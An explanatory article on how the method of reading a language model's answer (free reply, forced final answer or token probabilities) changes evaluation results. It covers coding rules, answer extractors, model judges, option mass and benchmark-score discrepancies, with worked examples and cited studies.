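# How the way of asking changes whether a language model appears to have an answer: free replies, forced final answers and token probabilities

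## Three places to read a language model's answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Researchers test these models by asking them questions and counting the correct answers, which requires deciding what each model's answer was. With a free reply, the model writes without restriction and researchers search the text for an answer. With a forced final answer, they add an instruction, insert words or restrict the output so that the model can write little except an answer. With a token-probability reading, the model writes nothing and researchers check which of several candidate answers it scores highest. Each method has its own read-out point, the place in the output or in the model's probabilities from which researchers take the answer.

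These readings often disagree. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put multiple-choice survey questions to Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. In over 60% of cases, the option with the highest probability at the start of the reply differed from the option in the reply itself, partly because the model began with a word like "Sure" or refused to answer. The most accurate method can also vary with the condition. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), free generation and two ways of scoring candidates were each the most accurate in some conditions for the same GPT model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that several models changed rank significantly when free-form replies replaced multiple choice.

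### How a model comes to write a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the model first computes an internal state for every position in the text, in each of several dozen layers, and that the next token comes from the state at the last position after the final layer.

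To turn a distribution into text, a program has to pick a token, append it, and run the model again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

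$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the answer whose token probabilities have the highest product. Suppose "New" has probability 0.4 as a first token, because it begins the names of several cities, and "York" follows it half the time. "New York" then has probability 0.2. "Boston" is more likely, at 0.3, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks "New" as the first token.

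Developers train a base model only to continue text, usually on a huge corpus. OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform the task a user has in mind (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, for example, it might well continue with more requests of the same kind (Fortune, 2022).

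A chat model is a base model with further training in following instructions and conversing. OpenAI had people write example replies and rank the system's outputs, then trained GPT-3 on both. This used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is roughly right, a base model and the chat model made from it should store much the same facts, even if they reply differently.

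Chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models. The chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into such a sequence, often with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Software usually adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and without it the model may continue the user's message. An evaluator can also begin the reply with an answer stem, words such as "The answer is" that the model then has to continue.

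Many recent chat models also write reasoning text before they answer, and templates often keep it in a separate field. This complicates the use of stems, because Hugging Face warns that starting the reply for the model closes the reasoning block. An evaluator who inserts a stem may therefore remove the reasoning as well as the freedom to ramble. The timing of a forced answer also matters. *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, a 2026 preprint, reports results for Qwen3-32B-Think interrupted after a tenth of its reasoning. Letting the model continue freely from that point recovered the answer to 70% of the problems, while forcing an answer there gave a correct one on 34%.

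### One question, three readings

The outputs and numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator asks a base model, and the chat model made from it, "In which city did Australia's parliament sit before it moved to Canberra in 1927?" The correct answer is Melbourne.

The base model's free reply is "In which city did New Zealand's parliament sit before it moved to Wellington?", followed by a similar question about Brazil. This is a reasonable continuation because a page with one quiz question usually has more. The chat model's free reply is a paragraph about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne after the colonies federated in 1901 and the compromise that produced Canberra. It doesn't choose between the two cities. Whether this counts as an answer depends on the coding rule, which is the evaluator's written rule for deciding whether a reply names an answer and, if so, which one. A careless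 rule that takes the first city in the text would record "Sydney".

Now the evaluator starts both replies with "The answer is". Both models continue with "Melbourne". (The same stem would get a city out of them for a question whose answer they cannot know, which is why forced answers need control questions to show how often a method produces a name regardless.)

Finally, the evaluator removes the stem, stops each model before it writes anything, and compares the probabilities of two candidates as the first token of the reply.

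| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply | More quiz questions | Discusses both cities, settles on neither |
| After "The answer is" | Melbourne | Melbourne |
| First-token probability of "Melbourne" | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| First-token probability of "Sydney" | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Token-probability reading | Melbourne | Sydney |

The chat model now appears to have the wrong answer. But it has put almost all its probability on openings such as "Australia" and "After", and the two candidates together get only 1%, which is their option mass. If the evaluator rescales the two figures to sum to one, "Sydney" gets 60%, which hides how improbable both candidates were. Its small lead may have little to do with the question, because "Sydney" could be the start of "Sydney and Melbourne both wanted the capital". If the evaluator had taken the probabilities after the stem, "Melbourne" would have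 come first, since greedy decoding had just picked it there.

The lopsided opening in the example is realistic. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a preprint, reports that the instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a mean probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems, while the base version spread its probability more widely. When the experimenters made the instruction-trained model start with less likely tokens, the share of correct solutions barely changed. For that model on those problems, the probability of the first token was a poor predictor of whether the solution would be correct.

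Researchers also combine the readings. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities of YES and NO at the first token in one arm, compared them after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning in another, and asked for a likelihood between 0 and 100 in a third. The prompts gave the same facts in all three.

### Counting answers and counting correct answers

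Over a whole set of questions the evaluator needs two figures. Let $N$ be the number of questions asked, $A$ the number on which the output states one identifiable answer, right or wrong, and $C$ the number of those answers that are correct. Then

$$\text{named-answer rate} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy when named} = \frac{C}{A}$$

and their product, $C/N$, is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Papers use various names for the first figure, among them response rate and attempt rate. Suppose one model names an answer to 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right, while another names 90 and gets 45 right. The first has the better accuracy when named, 75% against 50%, and the second answers more of the questions correctly, 45% against 30%. Someone who publishes only one of these figures has picked the winner.

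Reading token probabilities hides whether a model would have answered, because some candidate always scores highest unless there is a tie. The named-answer rate is therefore 100% by construction, even for a model that would never have written an answer. This particularly affects comparisons between base and chat models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators more often score probabilities for base models, which lack the question-and-answer format, and grade written answers for chat models. Written answers create a different confusion. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the outputs and the code that extracts answers from them, readers can hardly separate a model's compliance with the format from its correctness.

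Leaving unanswered questions out of the denominator is harmless when there are few of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) grades each question by dividing the number of correct responses by the number of correct and incorrect ones, which drops unattempted and partly correct responses. Those made up less than 5% of the total, and the prompts asked for concise replies containing only the answer. The same formula could drop half the data if it were applied to rambling free replies.

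### What a reading is evidence for

When the readings disagree, as they did over Melbourne, what an evaluator can conclude depends on the claim. People tend to confuse four claims: that the model wrote an answer, that it would write one if forced to, that it ranks one candidate highest, and that it has the correct answer stored.

Only the free reply shows whether the model wrote an answer without being forced to. This matters most to anyone who wants to know what users will get, and Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that judging generated text is the better proxy for practical use. A failure to answer freely doesn't show whether the other claims are true. In the example, neither model answered freely, the base model because it was continuing a quiz and the chat model because its reply was discursive.

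A forced final answer shows that the model will write an answer when forced in that particular way. The chat model wrote "Melbourne" when forced but not in its free reply, so it would be a mistake to treat the free reply as giving that answer.

The claim that a model ranks a candidate highest is about token probabilities, and it is incomplete until the evaluator states the candidates and the scoring method. The ranking can change with the method, as an example from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. When they scored each answer by the probability that the model would write it, "BMW" got 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When they instead showed the model each candidate and took the probability that it would label the candidate true, "Volvo Buses" tied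 for first place with "BMW Group" at 0.980.

None of the three readings directly tests whether the correct answer is stored. A correct forced answer can be a guess, and a wrong one can come from a model that has the fact but fails to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by degree, as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question. They scored the answers both by the models' output probabilities and by a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe ranked answers better than any of the output scores, by a relative 40% on average. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced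 it once in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that a model can repeatedly fail to write an answer without lacking the information. It is less clear how much this shows about "knowing", since a trained classifier may pick up information that the model itself doesn't use, and the study covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact without looking inside the model. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. In this preprint, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning text they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as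 encoded after one success on either of two tasks but as not known after one failure among the four questions. When the models wrote reasoning text, failures fell to 11–12% under the same strict test, so a good part of the apparent ignorance was trouble with retrieval.

Chat training can also widen or narrow the gap between what a model stores and what it answers. In a preprint, Laubrock compared six base models with their chat-trained versions. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and chat training fixed their answers. However, it made answers worse on average when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

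Studies differ on whether a model's probabilities reveal more of what it knows than its answers do. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on English by Hu and Levy, who found that asking a model which sentence is grammatical underestimates the knowledge that its sentence probabilities reveal. But *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), a preprint on how models handle emphasis in sentences, reports that forced choices beat sentence probabilities by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models. It also questions whether there has to be one "true" indicator, and loosely compares the two methods to producing and understanding speech. If that comparison holds, the two methods can give different results without either being faulty.

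## Reading the answer from a free reply

Reading an answer from a free reply takes five steps. The evaluator lets the model write, stops it at some point, finds the answer in the text, maps it to one of the possible answers and compares it with the reference answer, the one the evaluator treats as correct. Any of these steps can lose an answer the model gave or produce one it didn't.

Stopping matters because evaluators usually cap the length of a reply to save money. In the preprint *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) allowed five reasoning models up to 4,096 tokens per question on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies were cut off before the reasoning finished, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. For three of the models, the researchers searched these unfinished replies for phrases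 such as "the correct answer is" and found no answer in 31–55% of them. For the other two, they used rules that pick up a capital letter, which found no answer in only 4% and 8% of the unfinished replies but recorded a wrong answer in 54% and 66%. Some of these recorded answers were probably letters that the model had mentioned but not chosen.

A reply of "B" is easy to match to an option, but the models in this study sometimes answered with a word like "fornix" where the evaluator wanted a letter. Comparing free text with a reference answer requires a list of accepted variants or a judge who can tell whether two phrases mean the same thing.

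### Writing a coding rule

The evaluator should write a coding rule that covers doubtful cases before seeing any results. The rule below has seven codes. The replies are invented responses to the earlier question about Australia's parliament.

| Code | Reply | Does it name an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "It sat in Melbourne." | Yes, Melbourne |
| Several | "Either Sydney or Melbourne." | No |
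| Hedged | "Probably Melbourne, but I'm not certain." | Yes, Melbourne, marked as hedged |
| Refused | "I can't answer that reliably." | No |
| Off task | "Canberra is Australia's largest inland city." | No |
| Cut off | "The colonies federated in 1901, but the capital didn't exist yet, so until 1927 parliament" | No |
| Unreadable | "Mel}} 1927 1927 ##yd" | No |

Hedged replies are the most debatable. They count here because they still single out one city, but someone studying confidence might leave them out. If the evaluator records hedged replies under a separate code, readers can redo the count with or without them.

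Some replies fit two codes, so the rule also needs to specify which code takes priority. If a reply says "It sat in Melbourne" and then hits the length limit during an anecdote, "one answer" seems right. If a reasoning model hits the limit while still comparing Melbourne and Sydney, "cut off" is safer, whichever city it mentioned last.

Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, give a detailed rule for reading replies to questions with listed options. On a scale where 1 is "never or seldom", 3 is "sometimes", 5 is "very often", and 2 and 4 have no wording, the rule accepts "seldom" because it fits only one option. It rejects "often", which could mean 4 or 5, and "4. very often", where the number and the words disagree. It also rejects a paraphrase with no label. Asked whether it was typically unable to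 get what it wanted out of life, one model replied that it was "rarely, if ever, unable" to achieve its goals. The annotators coded this as no answer, although a more lenient reader would have recorded "never or seldom".

People disagree about messy replies even with a written rule. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the annotators disagreed about 126 of 600 replies. The researchers discarded these, which makes their test of automatic methods easier than real use.

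The share of usable replies varied a lot in this study, even for one model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro named one option in every reply to a set of school science questions but in only 64% of its replies on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro questions were harder, but the prompts also differed. Both listed the options, but only the science prompt included an instruction to use no others. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

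SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses an earlier and coarser rule with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The named-answer rate is the share of all questions graded correct or incorrect. The grades separate wrong guesses from unanswered questions, but they don't show why a question went unanswered. Jo and colleagues reused the grading prompt but call the third grade "invalid", which suggests a malformed reply more than a decision not to answer.

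### The first answer stated and the last

A program that searches a reply for the answer will often find more than one candidate. Suppose the model writes, "Many people assume it was Sydney, the largest city. In fact it was Melbourne." The model's answer is Melbourne, the last city named. If the model instead writes, "Melbourne. The politicians from Sydney never liked it," a program that takes the last city named will wrongly record Sydney, because the answer came first.

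Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, ran 18 search patterns in a fixed order and kept the first match. Jo and colleagues kept the last match, because reasoning models often correct themselves. But in one reply they print, the last single capital letter is a "C" that stands for a unit of measurement. Rules that look for "the correct answer" also fail on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, since the model may discuss several correct statements before answering.

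Sometimes a reply contradicts itself. One model was asked on which continent most Venus figurines, a type of prehistoric statuette, have been found. It wrote that it was Europe and then finished with "Answer: B. Africa". Under the rule Molfese and colleagues gave their annotators, such a reply has no valid answer, but someone who reads only the last line would record Africa. Both readings are defensible, and the evaluator's choice between them affects how good an extraction method looks.

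### Patterns, trained extractors and model judges

Evaluators with thousands of replies need a program to apply the rule. Pattern matching searches for fixed strings such as "Answer: B". A trained extractor is a language model trained further to pull answers out of replies. A model judge is a general language model that reads the reply, usually alongside the reference answer, and grades it.

Molfese and colleagues compared patterns with two trained extractors from the xFinder family. They ran eight chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 5,700 corrected MMLU questions and had four people label a sample of 1,000 replies. The table shows how well each method agreed with the human labels, and how well the people agreed with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and here has a maximum of 100.

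| What the prompt contained | Patterns | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | xFinder, 500 million parameters | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| A request to reason first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| A required answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five example questions | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

People read the reasoned replies almost as well as the others, but all three programs did clearly worse on them. Probabilities at the first token agreed with people least, at 74.7 when the prompt contained only the question and options. Requiring a format removed most of the programs' difficulty. But a required format is itself a mild way of forcing an answer, and it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points overall and 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions, based on the answers xFinder extracted.

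When xFinder and the annotators disagreed, xFinder had usually extracted an answer where the annotators had found none. To study this, the researchers prepared 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option while the conclusion gives another, and 1,000 more that argue for several options. The larger xFinder model classified only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. The failure on the first group is easier to excuse, because an evaluator who goes by the last line of those replies would accept the answer xFinder extracted.

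An extractor can also answer the question itself. The researchers wrote three versions of replies that endorsed no option. On the MMLU questions, the larger xFinder still assigned an option in 15–59% of cases, depending on the version, and 68–75% of those options were correct, compared with about 25% by chance. The smaller xFinder assigned an option in up to 97% of cases, but in the version with that highest rate it was right no more often than chance. An extractor with its own knowledge can attribute answers to a model that never gave them, which raises both the named-answer rate and the accuracy.

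Simple rules that look for the words of the options can do better than this comparison suggests. Stroligo and colleagues score each option by the share of its words that appear in the reply and choose the highest-scoring option. If two options tie or nothing matches, they record no answer. This rule matched the human labels for 96% of replies to a psychological questionnaire, 90% of replies to school science questions and 74% on MMLU-Pro. The best results from four trained classifiers were 90%, 88% and 65%. These classifiers were much smaller than xFinder and learned largely from replies built from templates, so the result doesn't show that trained extractors are worse in general.

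Three of the four classifiers never coded a science or MMLU-Pro reply as having no answer. Their labels would give a named-answer rate of 100% on both sets, but the human labels give 97% on the science set and 78% on MMLU-Pro.

For reasoning models, the choice of pattern can change which model scores highest. Jo and colleagues tried five extraction methods on three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on two 8-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek's R1. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B came first under two methods and Qwen3-14B under two others. The differences were larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a flexible pattern from a standard evaluation toolkit, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% and R1-Llama-8B scored 69.2%. When the prompt asked for a particular format and the program searched for it, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% and R1-Llama-8B scored 54.8%.

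The researchers counted a reply as wrong if the program found no answer in it, so a model could score lower just because it worded its answers unusually. Separately reporting how often the program found an answer and how often those answers were correct would have helped to locate the problem, though it wouldn't have recovered the answers the program missed.

Their remedy is to show the model its finished reply and have it continue after "Answer:", which adds a forced final answer to the free one. This raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 82.1% with its best extraction pattern to 87.1%. It also made the three Qwen3 models rank in order of size. In 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people who read the original reply agreed with the new answer far more often than with the extracted one.

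That hand check is good evidence for the method. The researchers also take the restored order as a sign that it works, because larger models usually do better, but this argument is circular if the aim is to find out whether they do. The model that reads the reasoning may also contribute something of its own. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it produced its own final answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B produced them from R1-Llama-8B's reasoning. Qwen3-8B may have read the reasoning more accurately, or it may have known some of the answers.

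Language models used as judges range from very good to useless. Jo and colleagues had several models grade Qwen3-32B's replies to trivia questions from TriviaQA, using the SimpleQA grading prompt. Qwen3-32B marked 3.1% of its own replies correct, while Qwen3-14B marked 49.5% of the same replies correct and R1-Llama-8B marked 93.9%. In a sample of 100 replies, human graders found 51 correct answers, and Qwen3-32B had marked 43 of those 51 as incorrect. R1-Llama-8B, grading a sample of its own replies, accepted 64 of the 70 that human graders had rejected. Newer and stronger judges may avoid such failures, but an evaluator can't know this without comparing the judge's grades with human grades on the same kind of replies.

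### When the coding rule decides the result

A coding rule can change the result even when the program applies it exactly as intended. In the preprint *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four chatbots with web search to recommend an estate agent, a car salesperson or an insurance broker in various European cities. Each chatbot got 120 prompts five times each, for a total of 2,400 replies. Żatuchin measured how often the chatbots named an individual person at all, so there were no correct answers to compare the replies with.

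Żatuchin counted replies in two ways. The first used rules to search for a professional's name anywhere in the reply, with filters meant to exclude companies, streets, and people in American towns that share the European city's name. The second counted a reply only if it named someone on a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn.

| Chatbot | Named any individual professional | Named someone on the list |
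|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 38.0% | 6.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 34.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.3% | 3.2% |

Both counts used the same replies. In the first, GPT named people more than twice as often as Gemini, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. In the second, the gap was 0.17 points and was not statistically significant.

The list was a poor match for the people the chatbots recommend. Only 26 of the 939 professionals on it ever came up. For Poland, none of the 600 replies mentioned anyone on the list, although 31.3% named somebody. Żatuchin therefore argues that the second column shows how far the two groups overlap, which seems right. The list would be suitable for studying how visible those 939 people are, but not for determining whether a chatbot names anyone.

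The first column also contains errors. In an audit, 155 of 160 detected names were genuine, but the rules found only 61.7% of the mentions of people on the list. The true rates are therefore probably higher, and the gaps between chatbots could change if the rules miss more names from one than from another. One filter removes firms named after a person, which are common among Irish estate agencies. Ireland had the highest naming rate of the four markets, 46.9%, before this filter was applied and the third highest afterward.

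GPT also responded to 140 of its 600 prompts with a question, such as which Dublin the user meant. None of the seven codes above fits these replies well, so a rule for coding chatbot replies needs an eighth code. If none of those 140 replies named anyone, leaving them out would raise GPT's rate from 21.8% to about 28%.

Żatuchin has declared an interest in a company that sells measurements of this kind. The preprint rejects the list-based figures, although it describes them as the strongest support for the commercial case.

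### Taking away the list of options

Multiple choice makes a model's answer much easier to identify, but the options also give the model information it can use to rule out bad candidates, guess, or recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. On popular benchmarks, models can often choose correctly when shown only the options.

In answer matching, the model sees a question without answer options and writes a free reply, and a second language model decides whether the reply matches the reference answer. This is easier than grading without a reference, since the second model doesn't have to know the answer. On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, recent models used as judges, including small ones, agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with the human grades, and so did judges without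 a reference answer. But a reference answer isn't enough to make a judge reliable, since the judges that failed badly on TriviaQA also had one.

In the preprint *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' answers to the same questions with and without answer options. They asked six chatbots with web search about one day's BBC reports in six languages, which gave 850 pairs of replies. The chatbots answered 86.9% correctly with five options and 70.2–71.1% without options, depending on which of three model judges graded the replies. The choice of judge hardly mattered because all three agreed on 805 of the 850 free replies, although agreement among model judges is weaker evidence of correct grading than agreement with people.

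Blind guessing accounts for only part of the drop. If the chatbots could answer 70.7% of the questions and picked at random among five options for the rest, they would score about 76.6% on multiple choice, ten points below the actual result. Ruling out some options would raise the score further. The options may also show what kind of answer the evaluator wants. For example, news reports of the same event often give different figures, and a chatbot that has found one of them can use the list to check whether it is the one the evaluator wants.

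The drop was largest for GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, at 22 points, compared with 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Multiple choice therefore made the weak and strong systems look closer than they were in free replies. The ranking of the six stayed the same under all three judges, whereas several models changed rank in the answer-matching study. Such changes are probably less likely among six chatbots tested on a single day's questions than among many closely matched models. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the questions, in four languages, while the others answered 150 in six.

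Even when a question is multiple choice, a program can fail to find the answer in the reply. In the main two-week part of the study, which used only multiple-choice questions, the chatbots had to put their chosen option between special markers. If a reply was still unreadable after up to three retries, Suzgun and colleagues counted it as wrong. Three model judges later sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. They attributed 137 (about 9%) to replies in which the chatbot had found the correct information but put it in a form that the program couldn't score.

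## Reading the answer from token probabilities

Reading the answer from token probabilities saves the evaluator from having to search and code replies. It takes little compute, is repeatable, and works on base models that would continue the prompt with more quiz questions instead of answering. But it requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models don't always provide. The evaluator also has to choose a formula for turning the probabilities into an answer, and different formulas can select different answers.

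### Scoring letters and scoring whole answers

The simplest formula applies when the prompt lists the options with letters and ends with something like "Answer:". The program compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

$$\hat{a} = \underset{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\arg\max}\; P(\ell \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the whole prompt, and "arg max" means the letter with the highest probability. One run of the model is enough because each letter is a single token.

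The alternative is to score the text of each answer. For an answer $a$ made of $n$ tokens, programs usually add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

This ranks the answers in the same order as the product would. Each extra token can only lower the score, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Length normalisation tries to correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

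$$S_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Length normalisation can change the ranking of candidate answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' question about the Volvo B58 bus, the correct answer "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" had 0.001. After normalisation, "BMW Group" was slightly ahead, at 0.114 against 0.110.

Which version is more accurate depends on the task. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested both on the largest GPT-3 model. Normalisation raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions.

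### Rescaling and option mass

Evaluators often want a figure that looks like a confidence, such as "60% for Sydney". To get one, they rescale the probabilities over the set of permitted answers $O$:

$$P_O(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{b \in O} P(b \mid q)}$$

The rescaled figures always sum to one, however little probability the model gave the permitted answers. The 60% for "Sydney" in the parliament example would be the same if both cities were a million times less probable. The calculation therefore gives an answer even when the model was about to write something else.

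Option mass is the quantity that rescaling throws away. Let $c$ be all the text up to the read-out point and $T$ the set of different tokens with which the permitted answers begin. Then

$$M(c) = \sum_{t \in T} P(t \mid c)$$

A token counts only once, even if several answers begin with it. In the parliament example, $M$ is 0.01.

Rescaling doesn't change which answer scores highest on a given question, so it has no effect on multiple-choice accuracy. It does affect comparisons of scores between questions, such as checking whether the model is more confident when it is right.

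### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, visitors to Hugging Face's public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between programs that all reported an "MMLU score". The table gives the percentage of correct answers each program reported for three models.

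| Program | What it counted as the answer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code from Berkeley | The most probable of the four letters | 35.1 | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| Stanford's HELM | The most probable token of all, which had to be the right letter | 33.9 | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 | The most probable whole answer, letter and text together | 34.2 | 48.8 | 52.7 |

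LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B under the first two programs and lost to it under the third. The choice of program also changed how much size seemed to matter. Going from 7 to 65 billion parameters added 28.5 points when the program compared letters but only 14.6 when it scored whole answers.

The first two programs gave very similar results, although HELM gave no credit if the model would have written something other than a letter. All three programs put five answered examples in the prompt, which probably made these models write a letter nearly every time. The programs worded their prompts slightly differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

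EleutherAI's harness later adopted the original method. Hugging Face was reluctant to call any method the best, since restricting a weak model to the four answer letters may help it too much. Scores were still hard to compare in 2024, when Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* gave this as the reason for a new leaderboard with standardised prompts and published raw predictions.

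### Competition between wordings

Scoring whole answers has another weakness, which Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition. A model spreads its probability over every possible wording, but the evaluator scores only the wording on the list. Their example is the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that has the right idea may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and this can leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than "Puddle". GPT-3 also ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the evaluator writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

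One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, if the evaluator can list them. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text $d$, such as "the answer is:":

$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in O}{\arg\max}\; \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

This method divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral text. A rare phrase like "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both, so the division compensates for its rarity. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model.

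To test whether competition between wordings explained the gain, the researchers reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. In the original version, the model might have to choose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" to continue "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", which removes the competition because the scored words are the same both times.

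All the formulas were bound to give identical accuracies on the reversed questions, because the scored string has the same length and the same neutral probability in both cases. Holtzman and colleagues take this agreement as support for their explanation, but higher accuracy for raw probabilities once the competition was gone would be better evidence. That accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. For the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the division method had reached 89.2% on the original questions. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. The individual examples show that wordings compete, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing that competition.

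Competition can't have changed which answer wins if the probability outside the permitted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. To check this, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probabilities of the full permitted answers, a measure closely related to option mass. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "Puddle", their total would be 0.45 and "Whirlpool bath" would still win. The parliament example is far from meeting this condition, with 0.99 outside the permitted answers and a gap of 0.002.

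Listing the options in the prompt and adding a few answered examples moves probability onto the listed wordings. With two examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the predictions made by the study's instruction-trained models. However, the same change made some base models, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, much less accurate, even though it greatly increased the probability on the permitted answers. This complicates comparisons between base and chat models, because a prompt that suits one may make the other less accurate.

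### First tokens and written answers

Scoring letters avoids most of the competition between wordings, but only if the model is about to write a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested this on six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten orders, and compared the most probable letter at the start of the reply with the option chosen in the written reply. They labeled the written replies with a trained classifier, which agreed with human labels on 99% of a test set.

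On these questions, the two readings differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of this, since the smallest model refused about half the questions and the largest fewer than a tenth. But the readings also often differed when the model did answer.

Refusals also affected MMLU. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so its written replies scored zero there, but reading the token probabilities still gave a letter for each question. The next table compares the two readings across all of MMLU.

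| Model | Readings that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
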